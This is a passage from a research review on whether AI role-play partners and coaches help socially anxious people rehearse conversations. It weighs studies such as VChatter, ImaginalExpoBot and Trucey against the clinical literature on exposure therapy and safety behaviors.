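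The team sought clinical advice in a one-hour discussion with a psychology expert who had a certificate in mental health first aid. They rejected flooding, in which a person faces the most frightening situation straight away, as too aggressive. They chose gradual exposure guided by cognitive behavioral therapy instead.

The coach, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4, first assesses how anxious the user is and asks where the fear comes from. A student who is afraid of talking to teachers might have to work out whether they fear the teacher's authority or being called to the office. The coach then writes a scenario, a character and a task for the day. The user can edit these before copying them into the text boxes that set up the practice partner. For example, someone who finds a waiter of the opposite sex too daunting can change the character from a waiter to a classmate.

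The partners have voices and animated faces whose expressions change with the conversation. The scenarios come in three levels.

| Level | Partners | Approximate length | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | One | 10 minutes | Order food from a café server of the opposite sex |
| Medium | One | 20 minutes | Order a meal in a restaurant |
| High | Two at once | 30 minutes | Play Truth or Dare with two characters |

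Zhang and colleagues had VChatter's AI partner use gentle words even when it played an irritable character. If the user ran out of things to say, the partner revived the conversation by returning to an earlier topic. Irritation and awkward silence are among the things socially anxious people dread most in conversation, and VChatter protected its users from both.

After each exercise, the user tells the coach how it went and gets encouragement and advice. The coach has no record of the conversation because the designers decided not to give it the partner's memory. It depends on the user's account, which may well be gloomy when the user is anxious.

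### Six days of practice

Ten students took part in the trial, which had no control group. All had Liebowitz scores of at least 60, but none had a clinical diagnosis. They did one scenario a day for six days, two at each level, and received 75 yuan (about $11) for roughly three hours.

Their average score on a social anxiety questionnaire for adolescents fell from 57.9 to 52.2 (p = 0.005), and the reported test statistic implies that all ten scores fell. Their loneliness scores fell slightly, from 48.1 to 45.8, and their ratings of how much they avoided social situations fell from 5.7 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale.

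Much of what the participants liked was the safety. Eight of the ten preferred practising in the virtual setting to practising with people. One enjoyed having time to think without worrying that slow replies would annoy anybody. Another felt that the virtual person wouldn't form a bad impression. A third, with a Liebowitz score of 87, was glad that the characters always supplied something to talk about. These are good reasons to keep practising, but they also give us reason to doubt that a participant learned how a real person reacts to slow replies.

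Some participants noticed the problem. One of the most anxious, with a score of 96, thought the gentle characters worked well in the low and medium scenarios but were out of place in the hardest ones. "They should be more difficult to interact with," this participant said, because people are difficult in real life. Others liked the gentle characters even in the hardest scenarios. Zhang and colleagues had set three levels of friendliness and concluded that they needed finer levels that users could adjust.

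The coach's advice was uneven. It suggested that one participant ask the waiter for a recommendation before choosing a dish, and he planned to do so in real restaurants. This is an ordinary social skill and a good reason to rehearse. But the coach also advised another participant to "view strangers as robots", and she found the technique useful. It probably does help her get through a conversation. However, it requires her to pretend that the other person can't judge her, so if the stranger turns out to be friendly, she can attribute that to the technique.

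### ImaginalExpoBot and the scripted fear

An AI can also make exposure easier to start without playing the other person. In imaginal exposure, a patient writes a detailed account of a feared situation, records it and listens to the recording every day. Many patients find the script hard to write. *Explore LLM-enabled Tools to Facilitate Imaginal Exposure Exercises for Social Anxiety* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ImaginalExpoBot, a tool to help them write it.

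The user picks one of eight situations, including a party, a job interview, a confrontation and asking someone out. The chatbot then asks about the user's past experience of that situation, the room, the other people, what the user can see and hear, and what they think and feel. After 10 to 15 exchanges, it turns the answers into a short script in the second person ("You step into the crowded room...") and reads it aloud. The woman on the purchasing team could choose the confrontation and describe the other person's face and the audience, which were missing from her chat window.

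Five therapists with an average of 15 years' experience helped design the tool. They advised building the scripts from everyday details instead of catastrophic outcomes, which keeps a scene believable and bearable. But for someone who fears that a colleague will snap, the snapping is an important part of the scene. A script could include it, because imaginal exposure, unlike practice with an agreeable partner, doesn't depend on the other person behaving well.

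The same five therapists then tried the finished tool, and 19 people aged 18 to 23 used it for two weeks. The young people completed 88 exercises, an average of 4.6 each. They chose parties most often, followed by job interviews and meeting a new roommate. Confrontations came fourth, with 12 exercises.

The therapists praised how vivid the scripts were. One expected a recording to cause "a small spike" in anxiety that would stay within what clinicians call the window of tolerance, the range in which a person is uncomfortable enough to engage but not overwhelmed. The tool asked about past experiences but didn't explore them or save them for next time, so it tended to treat fears superficially, and the therapists wanted more depth. One therapist also wanted the scripts to follow each person's triggers, since sounds disturb some people more than facial expressions do.

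Users mostly talked about being prepared. One said the tool had helped her avoid catastrophizing about a new roommate. Another was pleased with how an interview had gone "because it was planned and I knew what to do beforehand". Preparation is a reasonable thing to want from a rehearsal, but this user also seems to credit it for the success. One user asked for more situations, or the option of creating one. Another complained that the tool "just regurgitated what I said to it" and taught nothing about what the situation would mean. That complaint is close to a request for a partner, because a script made entirely from the user's own answers can't surprise her, even if it can frighten her.

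Wang and colleagues didn't report anxiety scores before and after, so we can't tell from the study whether anyone became less anxious. For safety, they also excluded people with severe symptoms, who are the main reason for wanting a gentle first step. Participants' average score on the Social Phobia Inventory, which runs from 0 to 68, was about 20, on the border between no social anxiety and a mild case.

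### Willing to practise, but ready for people?

Both studies show that some anxious young people will practise repeatedly with an AI when it is private, convenient and kind. This matters because exposure can't help people who won't do it. But both studies were small and paid their participants. The researchers recruited ImaginalExpoBot's 19 users by emailing about 150 people who had taken part in their earlier projects on social anxiety.

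The VChatter survey also provides some evidence against this argument. Six of the 36 students did not want a virtual partner and said they would refuse any form of social interaction. All six had Liebowitz scores above 60, and they made up nearly a third of the 19 most anxious students. Those 19 rated the idea of a helpful virtual partner 4.7 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.3 among the less anxious students. If gentleness appealed most to the most anxious people, these 19 should have given the higher ratings, as the more anxious respondents did in the 2025 survey by Wang and colleagues. This may be because Wang's respondents were thinking of a chatbot as a source of support, and talking about a fear is less daunting than acting out the feared situation. A gentle partner seems to attract many anxious people, but not some of those who avoid others most.

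VChatter's lower anxiety scores are even harder to interpret. The fall of 5.7 points is 0.53 of the standard deviation at the start. *Anna vs. Judith* (Hlynsson, Mechler and colleagues, 2026) tested two AI-delivered therapies on 102 adults with social anxiety disorder, and the people on the waiting list improved by 0.54 standard deviations in four weeks without any treatment. In the two Alena trials, untreated participants' scores on the Social Phobia Inventory dropped by 4 and 7 points. People often volunteer for a study when they feel at their worst, and some would have felt better anyway. These trials used a different questionnaire and lasted longer than six days, so they don't show that VChatter had no effect, but they do show that scores can fall this much without treatment.

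The students rated their own anxiety right after six days with a coach that encouraged them and characters that never turned hostile. Even if VChatter caused the improvement, a lower rating could mean that they now expected less rejection from people. It could equally mean that they felt calmer after a pleasant week or wanted to please the researchers. The avoidance ratings have the same weakness, because nobody counted how many conversations the students had with people before and after.

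A researcher could test readiness by asking the students how likely a real waiter is to be irritated by a slow order, sending them to a restaurant, and checking whether more of them order than in a group that hadn't practised. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that we can learn little from VChatter about anxiety in real situations, a question researchers have taken further with virtual reality. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) gives some reason for worry in the meantime. Users found AI companions a low-risk way to try out conversation and build confidence, but some also came to find human company demanding by comparison, so for them practising with an AI may have made the next step seem harder.

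The argument from access is stronger, but it also supports options other than gentle partners. *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026) reports a trial of a nine-week online program that asked 220 adults to carry out exposure exercises and test their predictions. Some received weekly written feedback from a therapist, some received feedback drafted by an AI and checked by a psychologist, and 44 worked entirely alone. Together they finished almost 14 points lower on the Social Phobia Inventory than people on the waiting list, who hardly changed in this trial. The trial found no clear advantage for either kind of feedback, or for feedback over none. Someone who can't face a therapist may therefore still be able to follow a set of instructions and practice with a real shop assistant, without role-playing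 the conversation first.

However, only about half of the people who received the program gave a final anxiety score, including 20 of the 44 who worked alone. Some of the others may have finished the exercises but skipped the questionnaire. Some may have stopped when they reached the first exposure exercise, and a gentle partner might help people like them continue. Researchers could test this by offering half of the participants a few easy rehearsals just before that exercise and counting how many in each group go on to do it.

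## The argument for practice partners that disagree and refuse

If the chatbot had played the forbidding colleague more faithfully on Wednesday evening, it might have answered the woman's objection with "We settled this in March, and you were in the room." Her polished sentence would then have been no use, and she would have had to explain what had changed since March while feeling foolish.

On the third view, this is the rehearsal she needed. A partner that always gives in teaches little, but the fault is in its behavior, and an overly polite human would have the same fault. Designers could therefore correct it and keep the privacy and convenience that attract anxious people to AI. An AI may even have an advantage over a friend. *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (Duddu, Min et al., 2025) points out that human practice partners often avoid being adversarial to preserve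 the relationship.

There are two reasons to want a practice partner that disagrees and refuses. First, people use some conversational skills only when the other person resists. Second, someone who fears rejection may need to learn both that it is rare and that she can bear it. A reader can accept either reason without the other, and the evidence for them comes from quite different fields.

### Skills that need an opponent

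People can't practise repairing a conversation with a partner who never takes offence, or refusing one who never insists. Even a partner that doesn't flatter the user can limit practice in this way. *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* (2026) describes Rehearsim, a tool that lets researchers try out their interview questions on simulated people. Users found that these simulated people were unusually articulate and cooperative, and often gave so much information at the start that the interviewer had few chances to practise probing incomplete answers.

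The best evidence that practising against an opponent changes behavior comes from *Rehearsal* (2023), which introduced a conflict simulator of the same name. The simulator is built on a theory that sorts the moves people make in a dispute into appeals to interests, rights and power. The woman appeals to interests if she asks what her colleague needs from a supplier, to rights if she cites the purchasing rules, and to power if she threatens to go to the director. Users watch a short video about the theory, pick a conflict or write their own, and argue with a simulated opponent. At each turn, the system comments on their reply and offers alternative strategies.

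In a test with forty people, some trained with the simulator and a control group studied lecture material on the same theory. Everyone then handled an actual conflict with a confederate (a person working for the researchers) without help. Compared with the control group, the simulator group used 67% fewer escalating, competitive moves and twice as many cooperative ones.

This result is impressive because the study measured how people behaved towards a human being. But the study couldn't show whether the opposition helped, because the control group had no practice partner. A much more agreeable simulator with the same feedback might have done as well. The researchers also didn't select people for social anxiety, and the skill that improved most was avoiding escalation, which the woman doesn't need help with and many anxious people already do to excess.

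### Trucey's difficult supervisor

Trucey, the system that Duddu and colleagues built, is closer to her situation. It prepares people to ask a boss for a raise, a promotion or time off. The user first rates the supervisor's personality, and the system matches it to the closest stored profile. It gives advice from negotiation research in small steps, then plays the supervisor. The designers deliberately made this supervisor "mean and resistant".

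Researchers tested Trucey on 267 adults recruited online, randomly assigning 134 to use it, 66 to use ordinary ChatGPT and 67 to read a handbook that covered the same negotiation theory in plain text. Sessions averaged about 26 minutes. Participants answered the same questions before and after, including one about their fear of negotiating and one about their willingness to start.

| Average change | Trucey | ChatGPT | Handbook |
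|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of negotiating | −0.19 | +0.14 | −0.10 |
| Willingness to start a negotiation | +0.26 | +0.36 | +0.31 |
| Psychological empowerment | +0.04 | +0.04 | +0.26 |
| Belief in one's ability at work | +0.05 | −0.19 | +0.58 |

Fear fell most with Trucey, but this is weak support for the third view. The handbook can't push back, yet it reduced fear about half as much as Trucey did, a difference that could be due to chance, and its readers gained the most in empowerment. Trucey reduced fear more than ChatGPT by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which falls just short of the usual threshold for significance (t = −1.8, two-sided p of roughly 0.07). Trucey also differed from ChatGPT in several ways besides the supervisor's temper, including the length of its replies, which averaged 136 words compared with ChatGPT's 363.

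The two studies seem to conflict on whether practice works better than reading. In the Rehearsal study, people who practised did better than people who had only studied, whereas Trucey's users did no better than the handbook's readers and on some measures did worse. This may be because Duddu and colleagues asked people how they felt about a negotiation but didn't have them take part in one, and a good handbook may make people feel prepared without making them any better at arguing.

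Duddu and colleagues also interviewed 15 other people, 11 of whom tried all three methods. Five of the 11 thought rehearsal was worthwhile, but they wanted "stricter pushbacks" and found Trucey too optimistic and too "agreeable", even though the designers had deliberately made the supervisor mean. The other six rejected rehearsal with an AI altogether. They doubted that it could reproduce the unpredictability of a real negotiation, and one said that a person might panic or freeze mid-conversation, which no AI could anticipate. Making the supervisor harsher would address the first group's complaint but probably not the second's.

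### Partners that hold their ground

If telling a model to be difficult isn't enough, designers need another way to keep it difficult. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Simulating Couple Conflict* that instructions given at the start of a conversation have less effect as it goes on. Their simulator trains couples therapists, who practise on an AI couple in which one partner criticizes and demands and the other withdraws. A separate controller decides which of six stages the session has reached, from greeting through escalation to wrap-up, and gives the couple new instructions for that stage.

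Twenty-one licensed therapists tried this version and a simpler one without the stages, without knowing which was which. They rated the staged couple as more realistic, and the gap was widest in the stages where the couple raises a problem, escalates and calms down. An AI can therefore keep up a quarrel that experienced observers find believable. The study doesn't show whether an anxious person would benefit from having an AI quarrel with them.

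A practice partner that is difficult no matter what the user says would be no better than an agreeable one, since in both cases the user's words make no difference. The Upstanders' Practicum, a simulated social media feed described by Yang, Jia and colleagues (2026) in *Attention*, makes the resistance depend on what the user does. In one scenario, a student has posted an embarrassing photo of a friend without realizing that this is bullying. He deletes the photo only if the user both explains why posting it is harmful and acknowledges that he meant no harm. If the user accuses him of bullying on purpose, he posts another photo and the friend becomes more distressed. Bystanders may also turn against a user who handles the situation clumsily.

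Thirty-four young adults practised speaking up in this feed. Twenty-six had never done so in real life when the people involved were strangers. Nobody withdrew, although some objected to particular posts, which the researchers reworded. A few people scrolled past the bullying. Others thought mainly about themselves ("I don't usually do this") and did not act until their attention moved to the bully and the victim. Everyone who got past these obstacles and came to see a public comment as a message to the wider audience then wrote tactful public replies without any teaching.

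There was no control group, so the evidence is only suggestive, but it counts slightly against the argument from skill. These people apparently knew how to object tactfully. The self-focused attention described in the Clark and Wells model seems a more likely obstacle than a lack of skill, and the treatment based on that model does not include social skills training. For users like these, a partner that resists may help mainly by giving them something to attend to other than themselves.

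### Learning that rejection is bearable

A fear of rejection has two parts, how likely the rejection seems and how bad it would be. Socially anxious people tend to overestimate both. *A comparison of cognitive and behavioral approaches for reducing cost bias* (Possis, Kemp and colleagues, 2013) suggests that social anxiety may be unique among the anxiety disorders in how much people exaggerate the consequences of events that are objectively not catastrophic, such as a social blunder. People with the disorder rate the consequences of their own imagined blunders as much worse than people with other anxiety problems do. According to the University of Waterloo's *Research Findings*, part of the reason is that a blunder might expose a flaw in them, particularly social incompetence.

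An example with invented numbers shows why the second part matters. The woman forecasts an 80% chance that a colleague will snap at her. If she rates being snapped at 9 out of 10 for awfulness, and we simply multiply the two, her fear is 7.2. A run of pleasant meetings might lower her forecast to 40% and her fear to 3.6. If a colleague then does snap at her, her forecast rises to 58%, using the same learning rate as earlier, and her fear rises to 5.2.

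Suppose instead she has learned that being snapped at is about a 3. She still thinks it 80% likely, but her fear is only 2.4, and it rises only to 2.6 when someone does snap at her. She no longer depends on other people being nice to her. Fear may not work by multiplication, but the example shows that an agreeable partner doesn't teach her that rejection is less bad than she feared, even if it makes rejection seem less likely.

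Therapists try to directly reduce how bad patients expect a social mistake to be by using social mishap exposures, in which the patient commits a small blunder on purpose and sees what happens. She might ask a passer-by for directions to the shop they are both standing outside, or buy a book and return it five minutes later. She predicts awful and lasting consequences, but usually somebody just looks puzzled and carries on.

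Clinicians who use these exercises report that they improve treatment, but it is hard to isolate what the exercises contribute. *Treatment of Social Anxiety Disorder* describes a 19-year-old, Luke, whose nine sessions combined mishaps with ordinary exposure, so his case can't show which of the two helped. The therapy that Leigh and Clark describe includes deliberate blunders, such as Clare's talk about household chores. It did well in randomized trials, but those trials tested the therapy as a whole.

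### When the feared outcome sometimes happens

Laboratory researchers have studied a related idea called occasional reinforced extinction, in which, unlike in ordinary extinction, the bad thing still happens every so often. Craske, Treanor and colleagues (2014) recommend it to therapists in *Maximizing Exposure Therapy*. For social anxiety, they apply it as occasional rejections and "shame attacks" during exposure. They say they routinely do this and encourage clients to seek out some bad outcomes.

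They worry about relapse, since a person who loses her fear of social situations in treatment may get it back after a single rejection. In their example, which is close to the woman's case, a fear of asking questions in work meetings returns after a rejection somewhere else.

Under the simple learning rule used earlier, this advice makes no sense, because every rejection raises the fear again. There are two explanations of why it might work anyway. One concerns the first rejection after treatment, which Culver et al. (2018) suggest brings back the old fear memory and so interferes with the memory of safety. If a few rejections had occurred during treatment, with harmless encounters before and after them, a new one could also bring back the safety memory. If this explanation is right, the method should help people who get rejected again but do little about fear that returns merely with time.

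The other explanation is that ordinary extinction is too abrupt. The danger stops so suddenly that the learner treats the safe period as a separate situation and doesn't revise the old memory. If bad outcomes become rarer gradually, the learner does revise it. In experiments with rats, fear returned less when shocks tapered off during extinction than when they became more frequent. A designer who took this literally would have the practice partner refuse often at first and rarely later, but this reverses the easy-to-hard order that most therapists use, and I doubt many frightened users would stay for a second session.

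The evidence is weaker than the number of recommendations suggests. Quintero, López and colleagues (2024), in *Occasional Reinforced Extinction as a Method for Relapse Prevention*, found 15 reports that tested the method and 18 theoretical articles that discussed it as a promising strategy. The animal results were consistently good. Of 13 human experiments, six found a benefit, six didn't and one was inconclusive. The most reliable effect was slower relearning, found in six of eight experiments. Only one study tested renewal, the return of fear in a new setting, and it found no benefit. This matters for social rehearsal because moving from a chat window to a meeting room is a change of setting.

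In the laboratory study that comes closest to social fear, Culver et al. taught 39 people to associate a neutral face with a scream. Those who heard an occasional scream during extinction were slower to relearn the fear. But the effect appeared only in how much they sweated, not in how strongly they expected a scream, and their fear hadn't fully faded before the test began.

Quintero and colleagues found only three clinical studies, none of them on social anxiety. The most relevant is an experiment with 74 adults who were afraid of snakes, also reported in *Effects of Confronting the Feared Outcome during Exposure Therapy* (Jessup, 2021). All the participants watched videos of snakes, and some of the videos occasionally cut to a snake biting a person. A week later, participants who had seen the bites had less negative expectations and were more willing to approach a snake than those who had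 seen only peaceful snakes. The bites were on a screen and happened to somebody else, so a bad outcome may not need to be real to be useful. It is unclear whether a snub from a chatbot would have the same effect.

### Snubs that backfire

A partner that can reject people may frighten away those who most need the practice. Craske and colleagues favor exposing clients to rejection, but they usually begin with the least frightening exercise so that clients don't refuse treatment. Some of the most anxious students in the VChatter survey wouldn't have talked even to a gentle partner.

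The simulator studies provide little evidence about this risk because none of them selected people for social anxiety. Trucey's testers are particularly unrepresentative. They had to have started negotiations before, at least by text or email, to take part, and 195 of the 267 had seven or more years of work experience. Their requests for stricter pushback are therefore weaker evidence of what anxious users want. However, one of VChatter's most anxious users also complained that the characters were too easy.

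Simulated hostility could also confirm the fear. A socially anxious user who gets a cutting reply may go over it for days, as she would after a real event, and conclude that she deserved it. In the exposures that Craske and colleagues describe, the therapist avoids reassuring the client beforehand that rejection isn't so bad, because this would reduce the surprise. Afterwards, the therapist asks what the client had feared, what happened and what was surprising. An AI coach could do the same, but someone who rehearses with only a practice partner doesn't have that conversation afterwards.

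Rejection by an AI may also fail to teach an anxious user that rejection by people is bearable. A patient who asks strangers for directions to the shop right behind her gets evidence about people, because the strangers decide how to react. An AI practice partner snaps because a designer or the user set it up to, so the user learns nothing about how often her colleagues snap. She also knows that the chatbot won't think less of her later, so she can tolerate its contempt and still believe that a colleague's would be unbearable.

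This objection is weaker against the argument from skill, because a good answer to "We settled this in March" is good no matter who she practised it with. But if she perfects that one reply, she will have another memorized line to lean on in the meeting. She would do better with a partner that raises a different objection each time, so she has to work out her answer on the spot.

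## Do safety behaviors block learning in social anxiety?

Clinicians ask socially anxious patients to give up safety behaviors, such as memorized lines, because they believe these behaviors interfere with learning. If they are right, a practice partner that always agrees probably interferes too. If safety behaviors are mostly harmless, or help people enter situations they would otherwise avoid, the case for starting with an agreeable partner is much stronger. Researchers have tested the effects of safety behaviors for about thirty years with electric shocks, spiders and conversations with strangers, though apparently not yet with chatbots.

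### A button that cancels the shock

The basic laboratory result comes from *Safety behaviours preserve threat beliefs* (Lovibond, Mitchell and colleagues, 2009). The 65 participants learned to expect an electric shock after certain visual signals, and that pressing a button could cancel it. The experimenters then turned the shocks off and showed one of the feared signals six times. Only one of the two groups could press the button during these trials.

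Finally, everyone saw the signal with no button available. The people who had already faced it without the button had lost their fear in the normal way. Those who had had the button still expected a shock and still sweated, although they had seen the signal six times without harm. The experimenters' explanation was that with the button there is "no discrepancy between what is expected (nothing) and what actually occurs (nothing)" (quoted in Blakey and Abramowitz's 2016 review, *The effects of safety behaviors during exposure therapy for anxiety*).

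Many precautions only make a bad outcome milder. *Do safety behaviors preserve threat expectancy?* (2018) tested one precaution that ruled out the threat and another that reduced it, across two experiments. It reports that ruling out the threat prevented extinction both times. In the second experiment, making the threat less severe prevented extinction in some participants but not in several others.

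Most social safety behaviors don't rule out the reaction a person fears. A colleague can still snap at someone who avoids eye contact or has memorized a sentence. Rehearsing with a chatbot that always agrees does rule that out, so the laboratory evidence fits this kind of practice better than it fits the everyday habits that clinicians usually worry about.

Precautions can also make a harmless thing seem dangerous. In an experiment that Blakey and Abramowitz describe, 101 undergraduates learned to press a button that canceled a shock. Some of them could then also press it when they saw a light that had never led to a shock. Those students later expected a shock from that light more than the others did. Van Dis, Krypotos and colleagues (2022) followed up this research in *Safety behaviors toward innocuous stimuli can maintain or increase threat beliefs* and, as the title indicates, reached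 a similar conclusion. Someone who rehearses a two-sentence objection ten times might likewise conclude that objecting is risky.

Pressing the button took participants no real effort. *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans* suggests that easy precautions may be especially persistent for this reason, and gives carrying anxiety pills as an example. A chatbot is about as easy to use, and most people already have one with them.

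### Does a bigger surprise teach more?

According to the inhibitory-learning account, the button does harm by removing the surprise. Gromer, Hildebrandt and Stegmann (2023), in *The Role of Expectancy Violation in Extinction Learning*, manipulated surprise in an online experiment with 101 people. Participants watched a gray sphere grow or shrink and sometimes heard a scream. The sphere's final size signaled the chance of a scream, which ranged from 0% at the safest of eight sizes to 80% at the most dangerous.

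The screams then stopped for forty trials. One group saw only the four safest sizes, so the silence was no great surprise. The other saw only the four most dangerous, so the silence was more surprising. When everyone saw all eight sizes the next day, the second group expected a scream less than the first did at the two most dangerous sizes. The groups had differed the day before in how threatening they found the sphere, but they no longer differed clearly at any size.

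The design can't isolate the effect of surprise, because the group with small surprises never saw a dangerous sphere without a scream. The others may have done better simply because they practiced with the spheres that frightened them. Either explanation counts against easy rehearsal, since rehearsing with a partner who is almost sure to agree resembles practicing with the safest spheres. Right after the forty trials, people who had practiced with only the safest sizes found those sizes less threatening, but not the dangerous ones.

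Efforts to make treatment itself more surprising have had mixed results. In one trial, 120 people who feared the physical sensations of anxiety practiced hyperventilating. Some continued without rest until they put the chance of harm at 5% or less. Others did three rounds with calming breaths and rest in between. The intensive group improved more, and a week later 10% of them tolerated fear less well than before, compared with two-thirds of the group that relaxed between rounds. But the intensive group also hyperventilated more, so surprise may not explain the difference.

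*Maximizing expectancy violation and exposure outcomes in patients with PTSD* reports no such advantage in a trial of 60 patients with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Half of the patients named a feared outcome, such as fainting or losing control, and estimated its likelihood. They then recounted the trauma and checked what had happened. Their expectations proved wrong in 81 of 88 exercises. The other patients recounted the trauma for about an hour without discussing predictions. A week later, the two groups had improved about equally in their symptoms and in their reactions to a recording about the trauma. Patients who had tested predictions did become less worried about bad outcomes, which seemed to be linked to fewer symptoms, so a benefit might have appeared later.

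Evidence about reassurance before exposure fits less well with the view that agreeable AI acts as a safety behavior. Gromer and colleagues discuss an experiment in which half of the participants were told, before extinction began, that the unpleasant event was now unlikely. Gromer and colleagues point out that this information should have weakened learning by leaving less room for surprise, but fear returned less in the participants who received it. Two studies of spider phobia and claustrophobia also found that using cognitive techniques to lower the expected danger before exposure did not make exposure less effective.

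So if the woman on the purchasing team asks a chatbot on Wednesday whether her colleague will be angry, and then speaks on Thursday, a calming answer may do her little harm. But these studies didn't test reassurance that someone can request forty times, and in all of them the participants went on to face what they feared.

### Dropping safety behaviors in conversation

The first clinical test in social anxiety, by Wells and colleagues in 1995, had only eight patients. Each had one session of ordinary exposure and one of exposure without their safety behaviors, in varying order. Anxiety and belief in the feared catastrophe fell more in the session without safety behaviors. With so few patients, the result is only suggestive, and the effects of the first session could have carried over into the second.

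Kim (2005) repeated the comparison with 45 socially anxious students in three groups. One group did exposure as usual, and two did it without their safety behaviors. The two groups that dropped their safety behaviors did better, and the best results came from the one told that the purpose was to find out whether their predictions were true. The explanation people receive therefore seems to matter as well as the behavior they drop. This is encouraging for an AI coach, which could easily give the explanation even if its practice partner can't test the predictions.

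In a study by McManus, Sacadura and Clark (2008), socially anxious people had two conversations with a stranger. In one they focused on themselves and used common safety behaviors, and in the other they did neither. They overestimated how anxious they looked by a larger amount when they used the safety behaviors. *Self-focused attention and safety behaviours maintain social anxiety in adolescents* (Leigh, Chiu and Clark, 2021) describes a similar experiment with 57 pupils from the top and bottom quarters of their year groups for social anxiety. The pupils were told to watch themselves and decide whether each remark was good enough before saying it in one conversation, and to say whatever came to mind in the other.

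| Average rating for the more anxious pupils, 0 to 100 | With self-focus and safety behaviors | Without |
|---|---|---|
| How anxious they felt | 67 | 42 |
| How far they believed their worst fear had come true | 57 | 33 |
| How anxious they looked to the other person | 68 | 50 |
| How much the other person enjoyed talking to them | 50 | 64 |

These are large differences for a five-minute conversation, and the less anxious pupils also felt worse and came across worse when they monitored themselves. But both experiments changed the focus of attention along with the safety behaviors, so we can't tell which caused the differences. They also measured how a conversation goes while someone uses safety behaviors, not what the person learns from it.

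*Sub-types of safety behaviours and their effects on social anxiety disorder* reports a conversation experiment that left out the attention instructions and involved 96 students who had never been diagnosed with social anxiety disorder. Partners liked students less when they talked less, kept still and avoided talking about themselves, rating them 65 out of 100, compared with 76 when they behaved normally. Partners didn't like students less when they tried hard to make a good impression, but students tended to feel more anxious with both kinds of behavior. When the researchers analyzed patients' questionnaires, silently rehearsing sentences, the habit closest to practicing with a chatbot, didn't clearly fit either kind.

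Taylor and Alden (2010), in *Safety behaviors and judgmental biases in social anxiety disorder*, came closer to measuring learning. They studied 50 socially anxious students and then 80 patients with generalized social anxiety disorder. Half of each sample did graduated exposure alone, and the other half also worked on dropping their own safety behaviors. Everyone then talked with a confederate who followed a careful script, so differences in the confederate's friendliness could not explain the results.

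In both samples, the people who had dropped their safety behaviors judged their own performance less harshly and more accurately. The patients who had dropped them also thought a bad outcome less likely at their next social event. The more they had reduced their safety behaviors, the more their judgments and predictions tended to change. This is the best evidence here for the first view's account of learning, because it includes a prediction about a future encounter. But the patients made that prediction in a laboratory, and nobody followed them into a real encounter.

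A second paper on the same 80 patients offers some support for the other side. As Blakey and Abramowitz describe it, patients improved whether or not they kept their safety behaviors, but for different reasons. Those who dropped them became less afraid of anxiety itself, while those who kept them benefited from approaching people more. Safety behaviors seem to have helped the second group enter conversations, which is what supporters of gentle practice hope an AI will do.

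### Thirty days of reminders

If safety behaviors keep social anxiety going, asking people to drop them in daily life should reduce it, even without formal exposure. In 2020 Cougle and colleagues sent 94 socially anxious people a text message every other day for a month, reminding half of them to avoid safety behaviors they had reported using and the other half to focus on the present.

According to Simply Psychology's *Reducing Safety Behaviors In Social Anxiety Via Text Message Reminders*, the first group used fewer safety behaviors by the end of the month. Their social anxiety was also lower, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). A month later, the difference was significant and medium-sized. The share of people who improved by a clinically meaningful amount was 40% in one group and 28% in the other, a difference that could be due to chance. More than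 a quarter of the participants had dropped out by the end of the messages.

A larger trial did not confirm the benefit. Zech, Patel and Cougle (2025) recruited 201 socially anxious adults through Facebook and Instagram and sent them daily reminders and a checklist for 28 days. One group tried to reduce their safety behaviors, while the other tried to reduce unhealthy habits, such as snoozing the alarm or scrolling on the phone before bed. Pacha reports that the first group cut their safety behaviors more, but the difference had disappeared a month later. The groups did not differ in social anxiety, depression, loneliness or self-beliefs at either point. Social anxiety improved greatly in both groups, by 1.4 to 1.6 standard deviations.

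People who gave up scrolling in bed did as well as people who gave up their social precautions. This may be because any believable program helps, or because volunteers improve anyway; the trial had no waiting-list group to distinguish the two. Participants may also have swapped one safety behavior for another. Or dropping a precaution may do little unless the person seeks out situations in which to learn something, which the program didn't push people to do. The result is disappointing for anyone who thinks safety behaviors are the main thing that maintains social anxiety.

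Evidence that safety behaviors predict a worse outcome is more consistent, but it doesn't establish that they cause it. *Safety Behaviors Predict Long-Term Treatment Outcome Following Internet-Based Treatment* (2023) followed 64 people with social anxiety disorder after eight online sessions of either muscle relaxation or training to interpret social situations less negatively. Those who used more safety behaviors at the end of treatment were more socially anxious three months later, even after the researchers adjusted for their social anxiety when treatment ended. Safety behaviors may have kept the anxiety going, or people may use more of them when they sense that their fear is coming back.

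A study of children aged 7 to 13 with various anxiety disorders supports the same conclusion. *Optimising Exposure for Children and Adolescents with Anxiety, OCD and PTSD* reports that children who sought safety more during exposure improved less. The association was medium-sized. Safety seeking included repeatedly asking others for verbal reassurance, which makes the study more relevant to chatbots than most. The study didn't follow the children after treatment ended.

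### The case for judicious use

In 2008 the psychologists Stanley Rachman, Adam Radomsky and Roz Shafran challenged the rule that patients must give up safety behaviors from the start. They proposed "judicious use", which allows a few safety behaviors for a limited time, early in treatment or at its hardest points. They reasoned that many patients refuse exposure or drop out, so a precaution that helps someone start treatment could do more good than harm.

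The idea has some experimental support. In 1974, Albert Bandura and colleagues found that people with a snake phobia who had more protective aids managed more difficult steps and did better afterwards. In a later study, 62 people afraid of snakes had a 45-minute exposure session with or without gear such as gloves and goggles. Those with the gear got closer to the snake in the first 15 minutes, but the others had caught up by the end. Milosevic and Radomsky (2013), in *Keep Your Eye on the Target*, found much the same with 126 people afraid of spiders, though those who wore the gear gained less of a sense of control.

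These trials suggest that a safety behavior can speed up the start of exposure without reducing its immediate benefit, but that the benefit may not last. In one spider study, people with and without safety behaviors ended the session equally close to the spider, but a week later only those who hadn't used them had kept their gains. In a contamination study, people who used a wet wipe after each contact did as well as the others at first, but some of their fear later came back.

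Allowing safety behaviors also does less to persuade people to try exposure than its supporters hoped. In two studies totaling about a thousand people, participants who read descriptions of exposure therapy preferred the versions that allowed safety behaviors early on. But when people went through exposure themselves, several studies found no difference in how acceptable they considered it with and without safety behaviors. Similarly, students who say they want a gentle AI practice partner might put up with a harder one once they have started.

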